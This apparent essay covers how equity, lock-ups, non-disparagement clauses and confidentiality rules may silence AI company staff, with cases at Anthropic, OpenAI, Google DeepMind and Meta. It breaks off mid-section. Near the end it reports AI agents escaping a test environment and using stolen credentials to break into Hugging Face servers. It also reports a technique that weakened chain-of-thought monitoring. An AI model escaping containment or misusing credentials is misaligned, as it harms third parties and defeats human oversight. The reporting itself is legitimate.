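If Hanna's warning lowers the share price, she loses money on all the equity she still holds. A 5% fall would cost her $15,000 on her vested shares. Her colleagues, many of whom she knows, would lose money too. The prospect of these losses can put pressure on her to stay quiet even if nobody threatens her. At Anthropic, whose staff reportedly held $232 billion of equity when it listed, a 1% fall would cost them $2.3 billion in total, an average of more than $400,000 each.

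The best-known evidence that employee equity discourages whistleblowing comes from research on accounting fraud. In 2016, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal published a study of stock options granted to rank-and-file employees at American companies accused of misreporting their finances. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so it can become worthless if the share price falls. The companies granted more of these options while they were misreporting than in other years, and more than similar companies did. The misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid a whistleblowing allegation.

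Call and colleagues take this as a sign that options encourage staff to keep quiet. They could not assign options at random, so other differences between the companies might explain part of the result. For example, a company may grant more options because it is growing quickly, and its staff may stay quiet because they are optimistic about it. Accounting fraud also differs from AI risk in two relevant ways. Exposing fraud reliably hurts the share price, and the employee can usually point to a broken law.

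Laboratory experiments can test the effect of shared rewards more directly, though with small sums. In a 2015 study, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi put participants in pairs. One person rolled a die in private and reported the number, and then the partner, who had seen the report, did the same. The experimenters paid both of them only when the reported numbers matched. Honest pairs would match in about one round out of six, but the pairs reported a match in about four out of five. People seem more willing to lie when a partner benefits too. But a researcher who decides not to publish a warning hasn't lied, as the participants did, so the experiment supports only the general idea that shared gains weaken honesty.

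There is less evidence from AI companies. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list self-censorship by employees as an obstacle for outsiders who check whether a company follows its safety policy. They also cite earlier work suggesting that staff may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not told senior managers. Telling a reviewer in confidence is much less likely than going to a newspaper to move the share price or identify the speaker, so it should be less risky for Hanna.

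### Limits that come with a stock market listing

A company preparing to list has legal reasons to control what its staff say. American securities law restricts public statements that could count as an offer to sell shares before the regulator has cleared the prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it gave no price or number of shares. It cited Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it keeps to a short list of facts. Companies in this position commonly tell staff to leave public comment about the business to a few approved people.

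These rules aim at promotion, and a warning that a product is dangerous is unlikely to promote the shares. But investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, so the company has another reason to worry about an employee who publicly contradicts it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic downplayed the danger of its technology "quite a lot" in its registration statement and mentioned existential risk only briefly. A current Anthropic researcher who made the same criticism would carry more weight with investors than an outside blogger, and would also get into more trouble.

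The lock-up delays share sales after the listing. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, though MarketWatch gives the day as Wednesday. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch lists further releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and a larger one after the company reports its 2026 results. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that holders of options, stock units and convertible notes have yet to receive.

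A lock-up stops Hanna from selling most of her shares before she speaks, though speaking doesn't lengthen her wait, because the lock-up applies equally to people who say nothing. The share price can move a long way in the meantime. Anthropic opened at $111.50 and closed the next day, a Friday, at $88.30. Someone with 3,000 vested shares could have sold 300 at the opening price, but the other 2,700 would have lost about $63,000 in value by that close.

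Insider trading rules can make it harder for safety staff to sell their shares than for colleagues who know nothing alarming. Employees may not trade on important information that the public lacks, so one who knows that an unreleased model has failed a serious test may have to keep her shares until the news comes out. If she sells them and then publishes a warning, regulators may ask whether she traded on what she knew. If she publishes first, the warning may lower the price she gets for them.

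Public companies typically let most staff sell only during set periods after each earnings report, according to AskFuzz, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting. A preset trading plan partly avoids this restriction. The employee fixes the dates and amounts in advance, while she has no important inside information, and a broker carries out the sales. Staff below director or officer level must wait at least 30 days before the first sale. Before its listing, Anthropic considered making rank-and-file staff sell only through such plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. If Hanna set up a plan before she discovered a problem, she could keep selling afterwards, but she could not set one up after the discovery. If the plans were compulsory, she also could not speed up her sales after deciding to leave.

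### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In seven posts, he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was acting responsibly. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*, personal blog).

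Coxon left Anthropic with no shares. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that staff had to stay for six before their stock vested, in an interview that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* the next day. Mills gives no figure for Coxon's grant. If Hanna had a six-month cliff, 600 of her shares, worth $60,000, would vest after six months, and an Anthropic researcher's grant in 2026 was probably worth far more. Coxon would have reached six months in early November, shortly before the company listed.

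Coxon offered the loss of his Anthropic shares as evidence of his sincerity: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about catastrophe to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon insisted that the fears were not a "marketing stunt". Giving up the shares makes that motive less likely, but he still held equity in OpenAI. He could gain if dramatic warnings made AI companies look more valuable, or if customers left Anthropic for OpenAI, its main rival. Neither motive fits well with his posts, which accused both companies of recklessness.

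The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September they had 169 million views, which paddo puts at 28 times the number for Jan Leike's 2024 posts about resigning as a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read them. Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

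Others doubted that Coxon had added much. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior and better-credentialed people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and attributes the greater attention to his warning to his reach and a more receptive public. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that competitive pressure would lead it to do so later. His posts are therefore better evidence of what people at the companies feared than of anything Anthropic had done wrong.

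Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose careful words for the press but expressed fear in private, according to a broadcast transcript from TPT, a public television station. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Associated Press counted two current employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he mostly agreed with Coxon but also set out how the company would continue developing AI, according to paddo.

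Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and its current staff presumably had much more unvested equity to lose than Coxon did. They may have judged that they would not lose their jobs for agreeing with a view their chief executive largely shared, and as far as is known they were right. Their example is less reassuring for a researcher who wants to publish a failed test result or accuse a named executive of ignoring one.

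The warning also seems to have done shareholders little harm. Ten weeks later, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nobody can know what it would have raised without Coxon's posts, but staff who keep quiet to protect the share price may be overestimating how much investors react to a general warning.

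### How equity terms compare at five companies

The leading AI companies differ most in whether staff can sell the shares they have earned. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Company | Selling vested shares | Start of vesting | Not publicly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private: needs the company's consent, so mainly tender offers | No cliff, under a change announced to staff in December 2025 | Dates and limits of future sales |
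| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026: lock-up ends in stages over about a year | After six months, according to Coxon | Whether ordinary staff must use preset trading plans |
| Google DeepMind | Shares of its parent, Alphabet, trade publicly | Not confirmed for AI researchers | Terms of individual grants |
| Meta | Shares trade publicly | Not confirmed for AI researchers | Terms of individual grants |
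| xAI | Parent SpaceX listed in June 2026: lock-up ends in stages to mid-2027 | xAI loosened its cliff in summer 2025 | Vesting terms under SpaceX, and staff's own release dates |

OpenAI's staff depend most on their employer's goodwill. The company was last valued at $852 billion, but by June its shares were reportedly in less demand among private buyers than Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). Former staff are the first to have their sales cut when a tender offer attracts too few buyers, so both the chance of exclusion and the discount for delay in the formula are likely to be higher at OpenAI than elsewhere. OpenAI's decision to drop the vesting cliff makes speaking out easier for new researchers, who no longer have to choose between giving an urgent warning and receiving a large first batch of shares.

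Anthropic had similar control over sales until November. The Next Web notes that Anthropic had to let staff sell some shares for equity to be a good way to attract them, but it also wanted to decide who owned the company. The listing has largely ended that conflict, although new employees still face the six-month wait that Coxon described.

Anthropic also gives employees other than the founders a special class of stock that has no economic value but, according to the company's registration statement, carries votes on a few matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of the board. The votes give staff some influence over how the company is run, but someone who resigns in protest is unlikely to keep it.

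Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can easily sell vested shares, so the main financial cost of speaking out is the unvested part of a grant. The same should become true at xAI, which PitchBook (2026) describes as a division of SpaceX, as SpaceX's lock-ups expire. The first lock-up release more than doubled the number of SpaceX shares in public hands, and The Standard reports that another 12.9 billion shares were due to follow by mid-2027.

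### Whether money from shares makes people freer to speak

Equity can also make speaking out easier. A researcher who has sold enough shares can pay a lawyer, live without a salary and turn down severance that comes with conditions. Beth Barnes, who sold all her OpenAI equity, is one example. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. On this view, recent recruits with student debt and no vested shares find it hardest to speak, and making staff rich is one of the best ways a company can help public debate about its products.

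Many people at Anthropic now have that kind of money. Some had sold part of their holdings privately before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The 10% that staff could sell on the first day was worth about $4.4 million per employee on average, based on the reported figures. That average is probably misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones, but even a tenth of it would support most people for several years.

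Selling shares can leave most of the financial cost of speaking in place. Suppose Hanna, after 30 months at her private company, has already sold 2,000 of her 3,000 vested shares for $200,000. Only the remaining $100,000 of vested shares is now at risk, so a 10% chance of cancellation costs her $10,000 and the delay costs $18,000. She still gives up $180,000 of unvested shares. Her total loss falls from $264,000 to $208,000, though having $200,000 in the bank makes it much easier to bear.

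Having money also does not give people a reason to speak out. Someone who has become rich at a company may feel grateful to it, or may trust its leaders because they have been right so far. Not all of the best-known critics had cashed out first. Kokotajlo refused to sign while most of his family's wealth was at risk, and Coxon left before he had earned any Anthropic shares, though he had OpenAI equity to fall back on. They may be unusual, and people who made the same calculation and kept quiet are less visible because they do not give interviews.

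Anthropic's lock-up offers a rough test. If hard-to-sell shares have been keeping its staff quiet, resignations and public warnings should become more common after the share releases between 15 December and 2 February, and again after the much larger release that follows the annual results. Many people leave a company once they can sell, so departures for other reasons will probably rise too. The number of people who criticise the company as they leave will therefore be more informative than total departures.

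## Non-disparagement terms in severance and employment contracts

A company can obtain a non-disparagement promise without threatening anyone's shares. It can offer severance in exchange for the promise when someone leaves, or include the clause in the employment contract before the person starts work. Anthropic did both until 2024. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London were still trying to have such a clause removed from their contracts.

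### Anthropic's severance agreements

Weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became news, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar agreements. He based this on private information and was confident that Anthropic had offered at least one person significant money to promise never to say anything bad about the company or reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity but thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad".

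A current Anthropic employee replied that their contract contained nothing like this. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's current staff could have said the same, because employees saw the release only when they left.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded in July 2024 that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing earned shares by criticising the company. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this routine use "conflicts with our mission" and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

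He did not say how many people had signed. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, which means many departing employees would never have seen the clause. One employee who left in mid-2023 said Anthropic had not offered him such an agreement.

McCandlish also promised people who had already signed that they could now say so publicly, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. The promise about safety was narrower than the one OpenAI had made to most of its former staff in May, which covered criticism of any kind. Former employees also had to work out what counted as a safety concern. A complaint that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy clearly would, but a complaint that it had lobbied against a bill, or that an executive had misled staff about a commercial deal, might not.

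Anthropic invited people worried about an old agreement to email its human resources department, so a former employee who wanted a full release had to tell the company she was thinking about speaking publicly.

### The dispute over secrecy

McCandlish said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Habryka asked whether this was a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew about had plainly forbidden it. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed that his agreement was "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms. Nanda added that he would not be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about it.

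In a follow-up, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He said everyone was now free to talk about having signed one, even if a secrecy clause had previously stopped them. His reply settles most of the factual dispute. At least one agreement was explicit, and the word "unclear" made the terms sound milder than they were in Nanda's contract. Other agreements may have been ambiguous.

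The secrecy arguably did more damage than the ban on criticism because outsiders could not know whose praise or silence to discount, as was also the case with OpenAI's agreements. One reader asked why Anthropic had not explained its practice in May, when the news about OpenAI broke. The company had begun to change its paperwork before Habryka's post, which suggests that the criticism was not its only reason, but it did not explain itself publicly in detail until afterwards.

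### What Neel Nanda signed

Nanda worked at Anthropic for six months. He received a cash payment under his separation agreement and had no equity to lose. After Anthropic released him, he published the main clause, which barred each side from making "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, including its directors, officers and employees. Because of the word "or", a true but disparaging remark could breach the clause.

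The clause made exceptions for disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law and for reports of crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities. A separate clause made the agreement's existence and terms confidential, along with the circumstances in which his work had ended.

Anthropic treated Nanda much better than OpenAI treated the departing employees it gave seven days to sign. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, offered to pay for one of his own choosing, and accepted some changes he asked for, but he didn't ask it to remove the non-disparagement clause. Nanda later wrote that he had "undervalued my ability to speak freely" and had not seriously considered turning the agreement down. Even when the process is fair, people may not think hard about a clause that seems unimportant when they sign it.

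Nanda signed before Anthropic had released any model to the public, so he could not have known what he would think of its later decisions. The clause had no obvious end date. After he was released from it, he said he was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended safety jobs there to friends. His main criticism was that it seemed too willing to advance the most capable AI systems and had not explained clearly enough why its position had changed. Many people outside the company were saying much the same, but for about two years Nanda would have risked breaching his contract by saying it, and anyone who asked his opinion of Anthropic had no way of knowing that.

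Anthropic released Nanda from both clauses when he asked. He said Anthropic's position on other former employees was still unclear, though he took his own release as a good sign. McCandlish said the company would continue to honour its own promises under mutual agreements. Anthropic could therefore free former employees to criticise it while remaining bound not to criticise them. OpenAI's general release in May, by contrast, excluded people with mutual agreements.

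### Whether optional severance makes the clause harmless

One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who ran a startup, defended the clauses as ordinary. He had received template severance letters from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. He argued that dismissals are often messy, that people who lose their jobs may not know all the reasons, and that the company usually can't give its side in public without creating legal risk or revealing information about colleagues. He also argued that confidentiality stops the next person from demanding the same payment.

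On this view, severance is very different from OpenAI's threat because much less money is at stake. Suppose Hanna's company dismisses her after 30 months and offers her three months' salary, worth $75,000, in return for a promise not to criticise it. If she refuses, she keeps her $300,000 of vested shares, so she can afford to give up the severance if she has something important to say. Under terms like OpenAI's, refusing could have cost her those shares as well.

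This is a good argument that the bargain is fairer to Hanna, but it leaves out the people who might have benefited from hearing her. Suppose she values her freedom to speak at $50,000 and the company offers her $75,000 for it. She will accept, and both sides will be satisfied. But if her criticism would have helped customers avoid a dangerous product, the agreement harms them, and neither side has any reason to consider that harm. Economists call this an externality, and it is the same size whether the company silences Hanna by threatening her or by paying her.

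Habryka's claim that the effect on public discussion is similar still seems too strong, because fewer people will sign when refusing costs them less. A researcher who believes a product could kill people is more likely to give up $75,000 than most of her savings. Severance clauses therefore probably suppress mild criticism more than serious warnings. Mild criticism is still useful, because when one former employee makes a serious accusation, journalists look for others who can confirm parts of it. A colleague who would never have gone public on her own may be unable to help because she accepted severance a year earlier.

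Non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements are more likely to affect staff who are dismissed than those who resign in protest, who usually get no severance offer. A researcher dismissed after an internal argument may get an offer in the same week that she loses her salary and unvested shares. She may know a great deal about the argument but be unable to afford to turn down the money.

Layoffs can bring thousands of people under the same terms at once. *Meta nondisclosure layoff pacts violated law, judge rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2024) reports that an American labour judge found that in 2022 Meta had unlawfully required more than 7,000 former employees to accept over-broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to receive severance.

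### The ban in Google DeepMind's London contracts

On 3 November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that some London employees of Google DeepMind had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the newspaper had seen one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Many staff had signed the clause as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

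A clause in an employment contract differs from one in a severance agreement in several ways that matter for public warnings.

| | Severance agreement | Employment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Some leavers, mostly people the company dismisses | Everyone it hires on those terms |
| What they know about the company | Whatever they learned while working there | Very little |
| What they get for signing | Extra money | The job itself |
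| What they lose by refusing | The extra money | The job |
| Effect on people who resign in protest | Usually none | Binds them too |

An employee who is offered severance in exchange for a non-disparagement term can decline the offer and speak. An employee who signed a lifetime non-disparagement term before their first day can do nothing to avoid it when they leave, and they agreed to it before seeing any test results.

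Google told the *Post* that it did not enforce the restrictions against former employees and had changed its terms for new hires. Staff wanted it to update the older contracts too, but it had not. A spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," a statement also quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

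Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, which some compared to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One told the *Post* that the technology was consequential and changing fast, and that speaking out was often the only way for the public to learn about possible harms. The staff were objecting to a ban on criticism, although the A.V. Club's headline calls the term an NDA. They would still have to keep Google's secrets if the company removed the ban.

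Because Google dropped the clause only for new hires, they could criticise the company after leaving, while the people who had worked there longest, and who knew most about its models and the decisions behind them, remained bound on paper. The change also weakened any argument that Google needed the clause, since a company willing to hire everyone without it from then on could presumably release the rest of its staff too.

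Google may have had an innocent reason for leaving the old contracts alone. Large employers often change only the template for future contracts, because amending thousands of existing ones is tedious and needs signatures from both sides. But Google could have waived its rights under the clause without amending the contracts, by sending each affected person a short signed letter. OpenAI had sent former staff emails to similar effect within a week of its own scandal.

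Google's statement also concerned people who had already left. Current employees had no such assurance. A company can discipline or fire staff for public criticism even without a non-disparagement clause, so the change the staff wanted would mainly have helped them after they resigned.

### Former DeepMind staff who spoke anyway

The dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 and publicly criticised Google. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She left because of Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). She explained her reasons in interviews and published her resignation letter, in which she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would have a net positive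 effect on society.

Another former researcher's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, accuses Google of giving the Pentagon its AI without restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It also says that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal and had largely ignored the researcher's warnings.

Neither person's contract is public, so both may have been free to speak. Google has taken no known legal action against either. This fits the company's account of its practice, but two outspoken people are weak evidence about everyone else, because a former employee who read the clause and stayed silent would not have attracted attention.

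Staff who wanted to change Google's policies were also trying to form a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) describes how two unions asked a British government body on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, for which about 1,000 employees would qualify. The campaign was mainly about military work. Winning the ballot might not have helped with the clause, because British law ordinarily requires an employer to negotiate with a newly recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays. By early December, Google had not publicly agreed to amend the older contracts.

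### What a clause does when nobody enforces it

One of the DeepMind employees who spoke to the *Post* said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google may not have intended that. A lawyer may have copied the clause from an older template years ago, and nobody may have thought about it since. Even so, such a clause can discourage people from speaking.

The best evidence on unenforceable contract terms comes from non-compete clauses, which forbid people to work for a rival after leaving. Some states enforce these clauses and others, including California, do not. In a 2020 study based on a survey of about 11,500 American workers, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that workers who had signed a non-compete were less likely to move to a competitor even in states that would not enforce it. Many of them named the clause as an important reason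 for turning down a competitor's offer. Their beliefs about whether the employer would sue, and whether a court would support it, mattered more than the law.

The survey could not prove that the clauses caused the difference, since companies may use them more often for employees who would have stayed anyway, but the reasons workers gave make a causal effect more likely. Breaking a non-compete is also hard to hide, as is criticising Google in an interview, because the old employer will soon learn where someone works or what they said.

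*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, a working paper by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, deals more directly with speech. After the #MeToo movement, California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted employers' use of NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct such as sexual harassment. The researchers compared employees' anonymous reviews of their employers on Glassdoor before and after the laws changed, between these three states and others, and between industries where NDAs are common and those where they are rare.

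Reviews became more negative where the laws should have mattered most. Few employers would have sued over an anonymous review, so some reviewers had probably been holding back because of agreements they had signed. The new information helped jobseekers decide where to work, and it helped good employers by making them easier to tell apart from bad ones.

Publicity about the laws may have encouraged some people to complain regardless of what their contracts said. Comparing industries within a state reduces this problem, but publicity about harassment may have had more influence in some industries than in others. Reviews of managers and working conditions are also very different from warnings about AI. Thousands of people could have written an anonymous complaint about a large company's culture, but only five or six might know that a particular model failed a particular test. A safety researcher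 would be easier to identify than a typical Glassdoor reviewer, so she might be more cautious even after a company had dropped its non-disparagement clause.

### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Companies seldom enforce these clauses. The best-known recent example of enforcement in the technology industry involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, who was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in August 2017. In her memoir, *Careless People*, she makes allegations about Facebook's dealings with China, its treatment of teenage users and sexual harassment by an executive. She was not an AI safety researcher, but her case is relevant to them because it shows what a large company can do with an ordinary severance clause.

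Sarah Wynn-Williams signed her severance agreement on 7 September 2017, two weeks after losing her job. In August 2026, Meta told a federal court that she had accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In the lawsuit she filed in June 2026, *Sarah Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), she claims that she signed under duress, because she needed the agreement to keep health cover for herself and two small children and to reclaim more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' travel and other business costs.

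She had also just lost 13,167 unvested stock units. They were worth about $2.2 million at Facebook's August 2017 share price of roughly $170, well above the severance. According to the complaint, they would be worth about $8 million today. She would have lost them whether or not she signed, but the loss made the severance harder to refuse.

In March 2025, days before the memoir went on sale, Meta began arbitration, a private alternative to a court case. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports that he concluded Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an urgent order. Wynn-Williams says she missed the hearing because Meta sent the notice to an email address that no longer worked.

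The order was in several respects broader than the contract behind it. The complaint quotes both.

| | Severance agreement (2017) | Arbitrator's order (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | No "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, its staff or its products | The same, whether or not she believes the comments are true |
| The book | Not mentioned | She may not promote it or, as far as she controls this, publish or distribute it further |
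| Earlier statements | Not mentioned | She must retract critical ones where she can |
| People bound | Wynn-Williams, and Meta in what it says about her | Wynn-Williams, her lawyers, her agents and anyone she controls |

The arbitrator had no power over the publisher, Macmillan, which had not signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale. It became a number one bestseller, though its author could not talk about it.

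### Meta's position

According to Ortutay (2026), in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*, Meta said an arbitrator had already ruled that Wynn-Williams's memoir broke an agreement she had made in return for a large payment. The company said she was using the legal process "to sell books" and called the memoir "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims".

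Meta has a point about the payment. Wynn-Williams was a senior executive who took a substantial sum in exchange for a promise that plainly covered a book like hers. If companies could never rely on such promises, they would have less reason to pay for them, and some people who lose their jobs would get less severance.

Its description overstates the ruling, however. The emergency arbitrator made only a preliminary judgement that Meta had "established a likelihood of success" on its contract claim, according to KQED. The order contained no findings about the book's contents, the complaint says, and a different arbitrator was due to hear the full case in October 2026. Meta calls the book false but has not sued for defamation. Under the non-disparagement clause, it does not have to prove that anything in the book is wrong.

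The severance agreement also barred Meta from making disparaging public statements about Wynn-Williams, but Meta criticised her publicly. Two days before the order, a spokesperson said that Facebook had dismissed her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". After the arbitrator issued the order, which kept her from replying, the same spokesperson called her book "false and defamatory". Although a mutual clause binds both sides, a company with a communications department and a large legal budget can risk breaching it much more easily than a former employee can.

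### How the order affected speech about other subjects

Wynn-Williams kept accepting invitations to speak about subjects such as digital warfare and artificial intelligence, and told the organisers that she could not discuss Meta or the book. In March 2026, Meta accused her of "flagrant violations" of the order. According to the complaint, Meta argued that other people at the events had mentioned the book, held a copy or used its cover in publicity. One of Meta's lawyers had attended an event and taken photographs.

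Meta asked for a penalty of $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order, plus legal fees and any income she had earned from the events. In the main arbitration, it was already seeking $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, plus other damages. The arbitrator at the time did not rule on the request, but in April he said she had probably violated the order if she chose to appear at an event where she knew, or should have known, that her presence would encourage sales of the book.

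At the Hay Festival in Wales on 31 May, she sat on a panel about technology and public policy but did not speak. The festival had agreed not to sell her book. Meta still asked for further sanctions, pointing out that her fellow panellists were critics of the company and that the controversy had increased the book's sales.

Most of this account comes from Wynn-Williams's own lawyers, who had a strong incentive to make Meta look vindictive. Meta says she was promoting the book by drawing attention to her silence, and her silent appearance did attract attention. But even on Meta's account, an order that began with criticism of one company had come to affect whether a policy expert could discuss AI on stage. She put off deciding whether to accept an invitation to speak about AI at the University of Michigan.

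In a November 2026 *Guardian* essay, Wynn-Williams wrote, "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself." *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes her fear of being "crushed and bankrupted". The order was still in force in late November, according to *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). By then, it had restricted her speech for more than 20 months without a final decision on whether she had broken the contract.

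### Why one enforced clause affects other companies' staff

Cases like this can change how former employees of other companies judge their own risk. Suppose Hanna has signed a clause with the same $50,000 penalty and plans to give ten interviews. If the company treated each as a breach, it could claim $500,000. She might also spend $200,000 on lawyers even if she won. The table shows her average loss at different estimates of the chance that the company will enforce the clause.

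| Hanna's estimate of the chance of a claim | If she loses the case | If she wins but pays her own lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $700 | $200 |
| 1% | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| 5% | $35,000 | $10,000 |

Before hearing about Wynn-Williams, Hanna might have put the chance at 0.1% and ignored it. If the news raised her estimate to 5%, she would have a serious reason to stay quiet, even though neither her contract nor her company's behaviour had changed. No public evidence shows that DeepMind's contracts set a fixed sum for each breach, so its former staff would find it even harder to estimate what a claim might cost them.

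A public assurance should lower the estimate, but the Meta case gives staff a reason to read such assurances carefully. Wynn-Williams argues that she relied on two of them. In 2018, Facebook announced that it would stop forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022, Meta's board told shareholders that it did not require employees to sign agreements with non-disparagement clauses "that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct". She says the company then enforced her non-disparagement clause against her through arbitration.

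Wynn-Williams's lawyers interpret those statements broadly. Neither statement promised to waive rights under existing severance agreements, and much of her book is about matters other than workplace conduct. Google's statement helps its former staff more because it refers directly to the clause and says the company does not enforce it against them. A former DeepMind researcher could show it to a judge and would have a better argument than Wynn-Williams has.

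She would still have to make that argument at her own expense if a new chief executive or an unusually damaging critic led Google to change its practice. A signed waiver would remove most of that risk, and Google would give up very little by signing one if it does not intend to use the clause.

Companies have a practical reason not to enforce these clauses. Meta's attempt to silence Wynn-Williams gave her book enormous publicity, and an AI company that sued a safety researcher for warning the public would probably fare worse. But the risk of bad publicity protects well-known critics better than obscure ones. If a company sent a private legal letter to a former engineer with no publisher and no lawyer, the engineer might stop talking, and nobody else would hear about it.

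## Confidentiality duties and dismissal for sharing information

If Google released its London staff from their promise not to criticise it, their confidentiality agreements would still stop them from publishing the test results behind their criticism.

The most likely penalty for current employees who breach confidentiality is dismissal rather than a lawsuit. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. The company therefore decides both what counts as confidential and whether someone has broken the rule.

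Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The same week, news broke that David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned and criticised OpenAI in *The Atlantic*. OpenAI responded with a statement about its safety measures and did not publicly accuse Robinson of breaking any rule.

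### The investigation before the dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, the independent testing group, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

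METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited the independent audit and that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. So how much METR had been able to learn was already a political question when OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact.

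OpenAI was also dealing with a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about a technique used in Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The article reported concerns that the new technique made Astra harder to monitor.

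All three researchers had helped start a position paper, written by people from across the industry, about preserving this kind of monitoring. Korbak had also investigated why it had become less reliable in Astra-class models. An employer looking for the source of the leak would naturally have considered people who worked on the problem, but that is not evidence that any of them was responsible.

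### What OpenAI and the researchers said

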